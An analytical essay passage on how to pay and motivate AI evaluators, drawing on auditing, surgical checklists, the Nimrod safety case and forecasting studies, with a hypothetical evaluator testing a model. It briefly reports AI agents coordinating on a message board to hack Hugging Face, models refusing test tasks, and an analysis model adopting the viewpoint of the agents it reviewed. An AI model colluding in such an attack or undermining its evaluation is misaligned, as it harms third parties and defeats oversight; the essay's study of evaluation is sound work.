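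Secrecy is a poor remedy here because Pell has to work for its information, and secrecy would leave it little reason to do so. The experts in Prat's model receive their information without effort, so they lose nothing by following it when nobody is watching. A more promising approach is to judge how carefully the testers carried out their chosen method, without penalizing them for choosing an unusual one.

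### How a minimum standard can make evaluators less expert

A regulator could require a minimum amount of testing for every AI model. *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgement, and Audit Quality* (Gao and Zhang, 2017) analyzes such minimums for financial auditors. In the paper's model, some auditors pay for the harm when they miss a problem, while others escape liability and do no work unless a standard forces them to. A minimum makes the second group do some work, but it also makes the first group over-test clients they have good reason to consider safe. This makes the skill of telling safe clients from risky ones less valuable.

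A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Half of all models are low-risk and would cause $200,000 of harm on average if nobody tested them. The other half are high-risk and would cause $800,000. A test with thoroughness *a*, between 0 and 1, prevents that share of the harm and costs $500,000 × *a*². An evaluator that weighs the full harm and can tell the two types apart will choose a thoroughness of 0.2 for low-risk models and 0.8 for high-risk ones. If it cannot tell them apart, it will choose 0.5 for every model.

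Telling them apart is worth $45,000 per model, so it makes sense to spend $30,000 per model on specialists who can do it. If the regulator then sets a minimum of 0.5, the specialists' judgment is worth only $22,500 per model, less than they cost, and the evaluator eventually lets them go.

| | Low-risk models | High-risk models | Average harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, no minimum | 0.2 | 0.8 | $340,000 |
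| Specialists, minimum of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $370,000 |
| No specialists, minimum of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $250,000 |

The rule looks successful until the specialists leave. It may still be worth having, because it gets an evaluator that would otherwise do nothing to prevent $250,000 of harm per model. With these numbers, the rule prevents more harm in the long run than having no rule if more than about a quarter of evaluators are careless.

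Gao and Zhang find the same pattern more generally. If the minimum is not already excessive, raising it improves audits in the short run, while auditors' expertise is fixed. It can make audits worse later, once auditors stop investing in expertise. Fees rise in both cases. A regulator who cares mostly about the next few years will therefore tend to set the minimum too high.

In 2004 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, issued a standard that required very detailed testing of companies' internal controls. Three years later it removed many of the requirements, conceding that they could encourage "a checklist approach to compliance".

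According to Gao and Zhang, the best minimum standard is lower for complex work and higher when auditors' incentives are badly aligned with those of the people they protect. AI evaluation has both features, so their results do not settle how strict a standard should be. But they suggest putting the strictest requirements on steps that need little judgment, such as confirming that the tools worked and that the model was not refusing the tasks. The same trade-off applies to checking the auditors. In *Audit the Auditors*, Gao, Lu and Yang (2026) find that expert reviewers who use their judgment do better than inspectors who follow a fixed plan only if that judgment is informative enough.

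### Five candidate measures for AI testing

Runs are the easiest thing to count, but a run may test nothing. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute review of 6,390 transcripts, which found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks. Anyone counting runs would have counted those refusals as failed attempts.

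Tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are a better sign of effort. According to research that Kirgis and colleagues cite, AI agents' performance on cyberattack tasks keeps rising by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the token budget. Two of Pell's failed attacks ran out of tokens, so rewarding token use might have helped there. But tokens are easy to waste, and a reported count may be false. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how a company selling access to a model could bill a customer for seven tokens when the model had produced four. In an evaluation, a developer that hosts the model can check the count itself, but a regulator would have to trust someone's records.

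Counting hours of expert time comes closer to measuring open-ended search, because experts can spend those hours on whatever looks promising. But it also rewards slow work. As with Gao and Zhang's minimum, an evaluator that must log a fixed number of hours gains less from hiring someone who knows where to look.

An evaluator can run many benchmarks and still test far fewer distinct things. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) estimates how many independent measures a set of scores contains. It breaks the differences between models into separate patterns, finds the share λᵢ of the variation that each pattern explains, and calculates 1/Σλᵢ². The result would be 6 for six equally important patterns and 1 for a single pattern. A well-known leaderboard with six benchmarks scored only 1.7. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), one pattern explained 67.1% of the variation between benchmarks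 but only 32.0% of the variation between individual tasks, so it may be better to reward a varied set of tasks than a long list of benchmarks. But these figures concern how tests rank models, and two tests that rank models alike could still expose different dangers.

Reading transcripts helps with both scripted testing and search, but nobody can read them all. Mohl and colleagues note that a test can use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. They built AI scanners to detect four kinds of flaw, including broken tools and leaked answers. The scanners found problems that random human checks would probably have missed, but they also overlooked some.

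Requiring a minimum number of transcripts is meaningful, because reading too few can't show that flaws are rare. If a reader catches 80% of flaws and finds none in about 75 randomly chosen transcripts, it is unlikely that more than 5% are flawed. A scanner that catches half of the flaws would need about 120 transcripts to support the same conclusion. To show with similar confidence that no more than one transcript in a thousand is flawed, the human reader would need about 3,700.

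A principal could also refuse to say in advance which measures it will reward. Evaluators that dislike risk would then spread their effort more evenly, but their rewards would be less certain.

| Measure | What paying for it would crowd out | How an evaluator could pad it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Repairing tools and improving instructions, which make each run more likely to succeed | Repeat cheap, easy tasks; count refusals and broken runs |
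| Tokens | Methods that get the same result with fewer tokens; search by people | Leave stuck agents running; overstate the count |
| Expert hours | Automation, quick methods and investment in better specialists | Work slowly; bill senior staff for meetings and routine tasks |
| Number of benchmarks | Writing new tests for the model at hand | Add benchmarks that nearly duplicate each other |
| Transcripts read | New attempts; slow reading of the strangest transcripts | Skim; pick short transcripts; count AI summaries as reading |

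## Do process rules lead to box-ticking in practice?

The multitask model predicts that people will neglect whatever part of a job nobody measures. To test this, researchers need to see both the process and the result. They rarely can in AI evaluation, but they sometimes can in surgery, manufacturing, military aviation, forecasting and auditing.

### One checklist, two results

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on a 19-item checklist tested in 2007 and 2008 in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Surgical teams stopped three times during each operation and went through the items aloud. Some items were confirmations, such as that the team had counted the sponges, while others were open questions, such as which critical or unexpected steps the surgeon foresaw. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before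 the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Thousands of hospitals then adopted the idea. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and after the change at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. The results are consistent with anything from a 20% drop in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which allows for a modest benefit but rules out a halving of deaths.

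Box-ticking is one obvious explanation for why Ontario's hospitals saw little or no improvement. They reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but Leape, a Harvard physician who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted these self-reported figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Even in the eight original hospitals, teams carried out all six of the safety steps tracked for only 57% of patients, up from 34%. These figures measure slightly different things, but the eight hospitals improved a lot with much lower compliance than Ontario reported.

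There are other explanations too. The eight hospitals had agreed to take part and knew that researchers were watching, and the original study had no comparison group. Ontario's patients already had a lower risk of dying, which left less room for improvement. In the original study's four wealthy hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also have been chance.

An inspector who counted only how often staff carried out all six tracked steps would have seen no progress at two of the hospitals, yet complications fell at both. The first, a wealthy hospital, carried out all six for 94% of patients both before and after, and its complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The second, a poorer hospital, did not carry out all six for any patient in either period, and its complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Its staff had started giving antibiotics properly to 96% of patients, up from 30%,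 and infections of the surgical wound dropped from 20.5% to 3.6%.

Surgery resembles only the routine part of AI testing. Doctors already know that antibiotics prevent infections, so a rule that gets more patients their antibiotics will usually help. A checklist could well improve similar steps in AI testing, such as checking that the model's tools work or that it is not refusing the tasks. But nobody has a list of steps that reliably brings out a hidden capability.

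### What happened when factories paid for quantity

Ontario's surgeons earned no bonus for completing a checklist, but *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) examines what happens when pay depends on the measured part of a job. The 126 workers, at five Chinese factories, did simple tasks such as packing clocks and alarm devices. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the products, and they could not trace a defect to the person who made it. In one round, usually a day long, workers earned a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. In another, the same workers got only a letter encouraging them to work hard. For the experiment, inspectors secretly checked every unit.

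Compared with the letter, the bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by an estimated 72.4%. Defects were still rare, with workers making on average 1.2% of all possible mistakes in the letter round and 1.6% in the bonus round, and output rose even after subtracting the defects. A clock factory might accept that trade, but it would be a poor one for an evaluator because a single missed danger can matter more than any number of extra test runs.

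The damage was clear only among workers who normally earned a fixed hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 29% and their defect rate by 97%. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced 3.7% more, with no significant change in defects. Those workers may have become less careful long before the experiment began, so this doesn't show that piece rates are harmless. Pell's flat fee, like an hourly wage, doesn't depend on output, so a new bonus for test runs could change its behavior a good deal.

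Quality suffers less when someone can see who is responsible for it. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, in which a bonus for quantity did no detectable harm. They also describe a study of journal referees, whose work is much closer to an evaluator's. When a journal paid referees to meet a deadline, they became faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

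Evaluators usually sign their reports. But a reviewer can't inspect a search that Pell never made the way a factory inspector can examine a badly packed clock and see what is wrong with it.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in midair over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. BAE Systems, a defense manufacturer, had drawn it up with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and the company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the government's inquiry, examined how all three had missed the danger.

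The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave nevertheless called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and came to treat the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave recalled in a 2013 speech to the Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, that the exercise had produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe while missing obvious risks. The review concludes that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

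Of these cases, this one looks most like an AI evaluation. Experts wrote a long technical argument about a rare disaster, an outsider advised on it, and the crash that proved them wrong came about 18 months after they had finished. Evaluators could easily make the same assumption. If Pell has tested ten models and found them all harmless, its testers may start writing up the eleventh before they have tested it properly.

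Nimrod is limited evidence, though, because it is a single disaster and Haddon-Cave read the safety case knowing that the aircraft had burned. Sloppy safety cases don't lead to public inquiries when the aircraft always land safely. The review does report problems in a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases, so Nimrod's was probably not an isolated failure. But the disaster can't show that the aircraft would have been safer if nobody had required a safety case.

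### Answering for method or for accuracy

Psychologists have compared process and outcome accountability directly. In an experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), people judged the attitudes of others. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports that holding participants responsible for the accuracy of their judgments dampened complex thinking. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates likened this to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure without advice on how to hit the ball. Experiments like this one led many researchers to favor process accountability.

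The advantage of process accountability seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability consistently improved judgments in simple tasks, where each clue counts separately. The advantage did not carry over to complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. A more recent study reports its result in its title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

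Interpreting a failed AI test is usually a complex task in this sense, because the meaning of a low score depends on whether the tools worked and whether the model was refusing.

Chang and colleagues ran a far longer test, in which 1,850 volunteers forecast world events over ten months. They answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All took the same training in good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their method, or both equally.

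Half of the method score combined four habits that had correlated with accuracy in the tournament's previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources. For the other half, trained readers rated how useful each forecaster's written reasoning was and how well it applied the training.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. A forecaster who gives 75% to the correct one of two answers scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. The table gives the score of each group's average forecast, and the probability a forecaster would have to put on the right answer to every two-answer question to get that score.

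| Forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the right answer | Readings of their comments that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 0.33 | 59% | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.30 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 63% | 8.2% |

Forecasters held accountable for accuracy made the best forecasts, and their lead grew over the ten months. The gap between individual forecasters was smaller than the gap between group averages, and it was not significant on one of the two measures of accuracy. Everyone learned how the questions turned out, but forecasters held accountable for their method had less reason to act on that information. Chang and colleagues suggest that standard practices discourage people from experimenting, and they cite a flight-simulator study in which pilots held accountable for outcomes improvised better when conditions changed.

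The study's *Appendix* includes a direct test for box-ticking. With each forecast, participants could tick which of ten training principles they had applied. Forecasters who ticked more boxes were more accurate, and this link was equally strong in all three groups. That counts against the ticks being an empty ritual, although diligent people may simply tick more boxes and also forecast better. Among people who ticked the same number of boxes, those held accountable for their method were still less accurate than those held accountable for accuracy.

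Readers rated the method group's comments as more useful, but that advantage largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for comment length and the number of boxes ticked. The comments also led more readers to change their forecasts. When readers changed a forecast, they moved it in the right direction 85% of the time, whichever group the comment came from. Process accountability therefore helped people pass on what they knew, though it did not make them the best forecasters.

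AI evaluators seldom have the choice that the main result concerns, because they may never learn whether a reassuring verdict was right. The forecasters learned the answer to about three questions a month. For evaluators, the more relevant comparison is between process accountability and no accountability. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, clearly worse than the method group's 0.33. But those forecasters had joined by a different route and received no training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

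The tournament's researchers also had three years of known answers from which to learn which habits the method score should reward. AI testing lacks such a record, but evaluators could build a smaller one by practicing on models from which another team has already elicited a successful attack. The group that was held accountable for both method and accuracy did nearly as well as the group that was held accountable for accuracy alone, so even a few tests with known answers might be worth including.

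### Careful auditors who find nothing

Process accountability needs a judge who can assess the work and ignore how it turned out. Financial auditing suggests this is difficult. Auditors are supposed to be skeptical, which means following up on warning signs instead of accepting a client's explanation. The extra work often uncovers no error and takes time the firm had not budgeted.

In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) asked supervisors to rate a staff auditor who had followed up on an issue. The auditor's judgments and actions were the same in every version, and only the result differed. Supervisors gave lower ratings when the investigation had found no misstatement in the accounts, even though the skepticism had been appropriate. Auditors who had consulted their superiors got better ratings, but they were still penalized for finding nothing.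 Working auditors told the researchers they expected to be judged this way.

A replication by Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), also titled *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found the same penalty, even when the file attributed the extra hours to justified skepticism.

Rewards can help, but an occasional one may do harm. In three experiments that Shipman (2021) describes in *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors*, auditors who received a reward for a justified but fruitless investigation treated it as a lucky break. They became more cautious about risking their good standing, and less skeptical on later tasks that contained warning signs. When a supervisor rewarded such investigations consistently, however, skepticism increased, according to Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*

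An evaluator's open-ended search is very similar work. Everyone can see what it costs, and it usually finds nothing. Suppose two of Pell's testers each spend a week trying equally good ideas on different models, and only one produces a working attack. If Pell promotes that tester and asks the other to explain the wasted week, their colleagues will learn to stick to tidying tables. Pell would in effect be rewarding luck, even if its rule rewards careful method.

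### Why some process rules worked better than others

One plausible difference is whether people understood the purpose of a step. In the original checklist study, a local leader at each hospital first learned where its practice fell short. The hospitals adapted the checklist to their routines and taught staff about it through lectures, written materials or direct guidance. Ontario required hospitals to publish figures but did not require formal team training. Yet 97 of its 101 hospitals ran an educational program or something similar, and the early adopters, presumably the keenest, did no better than the rest.

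Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms after Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety program, with no similar trend among other patients. Other parts of the program may have contributed to the fall. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reports that an American program with team training, monitoring and coaching cut infections after bowel surgery from 24.1% to 11.5% but did not reduce deaths. Training seems to help in some places, but it does not guarantee better outcomes.

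The cases also differ in whether people had protected time for the work. The checklist made everyone in the operating room stop and talk, so nobody fell behind by taking part. Under the factory bonus, workers lost money for every minute they spent on quality, and skeptical auditors had to overrun their budgets. A contract with Pell could set aside the third week and the remaining $15,000 for open-ended search before anyone sees the first results, so testers would not have to justify the search by its findings.

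The wording of a rule may also matter. Pell's testers could tick off "read the failed transcripts" after skimming them. They would find it harder to fake an answer to "Which failed attempt came closest, and what might have made it succeed?" The surgical checklist included open questions like this, though the researchers could not measure how well teams answered them.

Who keeps the records probably matters too. Each of the eight original hospitals had a full-time data collector with no clinical duties, while in Ontario an operating-room nurse often recorded compliance. None of these studies changed such conditions one at a time, so nobody knows which matters most. In his lecture *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) instead emphasizes attitude, arguing that building a safety case can be tedious or rewarding depending on the attitude of the people doing it.

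## Would a fixed fee and commitment to the mission work better?

Suppose nobody can grade Pell's log, and nobody will ever learn whether Tamarind-5 could have taken over a network. Pay then can't depend on effort or outcome, so Pell gets its $300,000 whatever its testers do in the third week. A flat fee at least doesn't encourage the testers to favor the tasks that are easiest to count, but it gives them no financial reason to search, so they will search only if they want to find the danger.

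Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model workers like this, such as doctors committed to saving lives. A project succeeds with probability *e*, which is the agent's effort, and effort costs the agent ½*e*². The agent gets a bonus *b* if the project succeeds, and also values success itself at *m*. The best choice for the agent is

*e* = *b* + *m*

If nobody can observe success, the bonus *b* has to be zero and effort equals motivation, *m*. Motivation still produces effort because a tester who wants to find a dangerous capability wants to find it whether or not anyone else knows. Even when success is visible, Besley and Ghatak find that the best bonus is zero if the agent cares about success at least as much as the principal does and has no better offer elsewhere.

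Suppose finding an existing capability with probability *e* costs a tester $50,000 × *e*². A tester who values finding it at $60,000 will choose a probability of 60%, and one who cares only about money will choose zero. A third tester, who joined Pell to study deception and finds network attacks dull, might value finding it at only $20,000 and would then choose 20%. So the object of the testers' commitment matters as well as its strength. In Besley and Ghatak's model, agents end up working for principals who share their mission, because well-matched pairs produce more.

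Motivated people are also cheaper to hire. After accounting for effort, the first tester gets $18,000 worth of satisfaction from the job and would accept up to that much less pay than elsewhere. But developers can hire the tester away by raising their salaries by more than that. Besley and Ghatak expect organizations with a mission to respond to such competition by offering more incentive pay. An evaluator with nothing to measure can't do that and would have to raise the fixed salary instead.

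### When a bonus weakens commitment

Adding even a small bonus to the fixed fee can backfire. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models people as doing good deeds because they care about the result, are paid, and want to seem generous and not greedy. Payment makes a deed weaker evidence of generosity. If Pell's testers earn a bonus for searching, onlookers can no longer tell whether they did it for safety or for the money, and the testers may be unsure themselves. The paper cites a study in which schoolchildren collecting for charity raised less money when they received performance pay.

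Their earlier paper, *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), models what a reward reveals about the person offering it. A manager who offers a large bonus may reveal that the job is unpleasant, while one who offers little shows trust. A large bonus discourages the agent only if the manager knows something the agent doesn't and is more eager to offer the bonus when that information is bad. If the manager is more eager to offer it when the information is good, the bonus increases motivation.

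A bounty for a working attack could discourage testers in this way. Tamarind knows its model better than Pell does. If it is sure that the model can't take over a network, it can promise $1 million at almost no expected cost, and testers who realize this may conclude that searching is pointless. A regulator offering the bounty would not send that message if it knew no more about the model than Pell does. Bénabou and Tirole also find that a principal can sometimes show confidence in an agent with a higher fixed payment, so a generous flat fee may show confidence in the testers as well as cover their costs.

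Motivation and bonuses can still work together if offering a bonus doesn't destroy the motivation. In the earlier example of a graded log, the testers needed a bonus of at least $50,000 to make $30,000 of extra care worthwhile. If they already value a proper search at $20,000, the bonus has to cover only the remaining $10,000, and about $17,000 is enough. If offering a bonus halves that value to $10,000, the bonus has to be about $33,000.

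Suppose that the testers value the search at $30,000, so they would do it without being paid for it. A $5,000 bonus adds $3,000 of incentive on average. If the bonus also halves their commitment, it removes $15,000 of incentive, and they stop searching.

The halving is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the effect among AI evaluators. Large effects do occur in other settings. In a survey that Bénabou and Tirole cite, Swiss support for hosting a nuclear waste site fell by half when the government offered compensation. In an experiment, paying people a little for each correct answer on an intelligence test lowered their scores, though a large enough payment did not. But plenty of evidence also shows workers responding to incentives in the ordinary way, as the factory workers in the previous section did. The safest conclusion is that a token bonus is a bad idea where commitment is strong.

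### Reputation as a substitute for pay

Even on a flat fee, an evaluator may work hard today to win contracts, grants or jobs later. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) analyze this motive in *The Economics of Career Concerns*. In a simple version, observers see a result that is the sum of the agent's talent, effort and luck. They know roughly how hard agents work, so they treat an unusually good result as partly a sign of talent. One more unit of effort raises their estimate of the agent's talent by

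*V*ₜ / (*V*ₜ + *V*ₗ)

*V*ₜ is how much talent varies between agents, and *V*ₗ is how much luck varies. If the two are equal, each unit of effort raises an agent's apparent talent by half a unit. The incentive weakens as luck obscures more of the result, and it vanishes if observers see nothing that depends on effort.

A broad remit also weakens it. If the same talent affects *k* separate tasks and observers see all the results, the expression becomes *V*ₜ / (*kV*ₜ + *V*ₗ). With equal variation in talent and luck, it falls from 1/2 for one task to 1/5 for four. Observers who see four results can judge the agent's talent better, so extra effort on one task changes their opinion less. If people could see how well each test went, an evaluator that tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and sabotage would gain less from extra effort than a specialist.

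Observers mostly can't tell how good an AI evaluator's work is. They can see whether a report is clear, whether it contains a striking demonstration and whether the evaluator was pleasant to deal with. Reputation rewards those things, and it can also push experts toward conventional methods, as in Prat's model. Its effect also depends on who is judging. A government may prefer an evaluator known for stubbornness, while a developer deciding which evaluators to give access may prefer one known for tact.

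### Who applies for the job

If contracts can't make people care about the mission, principals can try to hire people who already do. Two field experiments with health workers tested whether better prospects drive such people away, and reached different conclusions.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia, where the researchers worked with the government to recruit for a new community health post. Across 48 districts, they randomly varied whether the recruitment posters emphasized career advancement or service to the community. Everyone hired had the same pay and prospects, so later differences came from who had applied. The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but the people hired from that pool were more talented than those hired through the service posters and just as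 public-spirited. They also made 29% more household visits, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25% lower.

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) studies recruitment for a new and unfamiliar job promoting health in Ugandan villages. Deserranno randomly varied how much potential applicants in 315 villages expected to earn. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants and made the post easier to fill. But they also led people to think the job did less for the community, which discouraged the most socially motivated candidates. Those candidates stayed longer and performed better when they took the job.

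The results may differ because Zambia's recruiters could choose the best from a large pool, so it didn't matter that the average applicant cared less. In Uganda, the offer changed what people thought the job was. An evaluator with many applicants and a good way to test them could probably advertise careers without losing its mission. Testing applicants is harder in AI evaluation, though. The researchers in both experiments knew that they had hired the right people because they could count health workers' visits or watch how they performed.

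### How evaluators pay their bills in 2026

METR is the clearest example of an evaluator that relies on mission instead of fees. Its money comes mainly from donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It also gets money from the UK AI Security Institute, itself an evaluator, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones.

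The UK AI Security Institute depends on a public budget. Taxpayers and donors don't sell AI models, but they can change their minds about what an evaluator should study. Besley and Ghatak warn that staff will be less motivated, and so less productive, if a funder imposes a different mission. They conjecture that organizations with an endowment do better because they don't have to follow each new funder's interests.

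The developer pays Pell a fee, which is the hardest kind of arrangement to trace. Most contracts are private, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the field's income comes from the companies being tested. Organizations without large donors may find it difficult to sustain unpaid pilots like Transluce's.

Developers also give evaluators things other than money. METR describes the free tokens it gets from AI companies as "significant", and it also needs the companies' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, dating from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese and free to download.

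### The $400,000 investigation

The largest known gift of this kind came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much to read in six days, so they had AI agents read most of it.

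Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigation used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free. METR gives the same figure in its own account, but as a rough estimate. METR took no payment, so the figure is not a fee, and it excludes the investigators' time. The credits came to about $67,000 a day, more than Pell's computing budget for a whole evaluation.

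A rich donor could have bought those credits, but not everything else OpenAI supplied. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit on its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It let them use the model without the filters that had blocked some of their cybersecurity work. It had planned a two-day visit, and invited them back twice when their data proved incomplete. But OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information. The seven agreed questions did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern.

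Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this influenced judgment calls they made while drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The investigators were under that pressure because they wanted companies to keep sharing information about serious incidents, which is part of METR's mission, and not because they were greedy. Commitment to a mission can therefore make dependence on access worse. An evaluator that cared only about its fee might also worry about access, but a different contract could remove that worry. An evaluator that believes its future investigations will prevent disasters would still have a reason to be tactful even if its funding were fully independent.

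### What commitment leaves out

Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone can see who is motivated and by what. A principal can see only what Pell's testers say and what they have given up. Low pay is one possible test of motivation. If Pell pays $10,000 less than other employers, the tester who gets $18,000 of satisfaction from the job will still take it, and one who cares only about money will go elsewhere. But someone who plans to spend a year at Pell and then move to a well-paid job at a developer would also accept the lower salary, as would a wealthy enthusiast with little talent. A more skillful but less devoted tester might turn it down.

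Evaluators who want to find a danger also need to know how. The Hugging Face investigators were skilled and committed, and still had trouble. Their AI agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Most of the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. The investigators disclosed all this and expect they missed other errors.

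Sincere people may also all overlook the same risks. Testers who join an evaluator because they fear that AI will escape human control may look hard for scheming and less hard for a dull route to a biological weapon. They may also read too much into an ambiguous transcript. Besley and Ghatak find that organizations whose staff share a mission tend to resist even useful changes that would make the work less appealing to staff.

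Hiring more evaluators helps less when they think alike. Suppose three evaluators each miss a certain capability 40% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it about 6% of the time. The figure rises to about 21% if half of each evaluator's misses come from an assumption all three share.

### Choosing people and protecting them

Some of these weaknesses have partial remedies that don't require observing effort or outcomes in a real evaluation. An evaluator can test applicants on models whose dangerous capabilities another team has already demonstrated, and hire those who find the capabilities. This measures skill directly, and the Zambian experiment suggests that employers can select for skill without giving up commitment. The test is weaker evidence of whether people will work as hard once they have the job.

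Secure posts would help testers deliver bad news. A tester with a five-year contract can displease a developer without worrying about next month's salary, and a waiting period before taking a job at a company whose models they tested would reduce the temptation to please it. But testers with secure posts also have less reason to prove their ability, which weakens the reputational motive in Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole's model. This trade seems reasonable where reputation depends mostly on keeping developers happy, but not where other experts can judge the work.

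Funding rules can separate evaluators from the money of the companies they test. METR's ban on company donations does this, and the EU's independence criteria for evaluators are meant to. Computing credits could work the same way. Developers could pay into a common fund according to their size, and a third party could distribute the credits, so that no evaluator would depend on the company it was investigating for its computing budget. Besley and Ghatak suggest having a board of trustees guard an organization's mission, and they see value in having many organizations with different missions. In AI testing, that is a reason to fund evaluators who disagree about which dangers matter, including some who doubt that the popular ones are real.

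Access is harder to fix this way. A common fund could have covered the $400,000 in credits, but OpenAI would still have decided which transcripts the investigators saw and whether to invite them back.

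## What records can show how hard an evaluator tried?

Pell's published report leaves out most of what an outside reader would need to judge the search behind it, including the attacks that ran out of tokens, the unspent $15,000 and the week spent tidying tables.

A record of elicitation would show readers how hard an evaluator tried. In July 2026, testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union published advice on what to keep in such a record, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Best Practice* recommends that whenever testers change an instruction or a setting, they record the change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also recommends that they list the settings they tried and dropped, keep complete logs, label each run as debugging, tuning or final testing, and document any faults they find.

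Here is what such a record might contain for Pell's test, with some further invented details.

| Entry | Pell's record | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Helpful-only Tamarind-5, as supplied in week one | Whether Tamarind released the same model, and whether refusals could explain the failures |
| Prompts and tools | One set of instructions for all forty tasks; a command line and common hacking tools | Whether anyone adapted the set-up to this model |
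| Attempts per task | Ten | How rare a success the test could have missed |
| Token budget | 100 million per network attempt; two of ten attempts hit the limit | Whether the model ran out of ability or out of budget |
| Further training | None | Whether a powerful way of drawing out ability remains untried |
| Expert hours | 120 on set-up and repairs, 120 on running the tests, none on new methods | How much skilled search took place |
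| Transcripts read | All ten network attempts; 30 of the other 390 | Whether anyone checked why attempts failed |
| Bugs fixed | One fault that cut commands off too soon, repaired before the final runs | Whether the failures came from the test itself |
| Reason for stopping | Blank; $15,000 unspent | Whether Pell ran out of money, time, ideas or interest |

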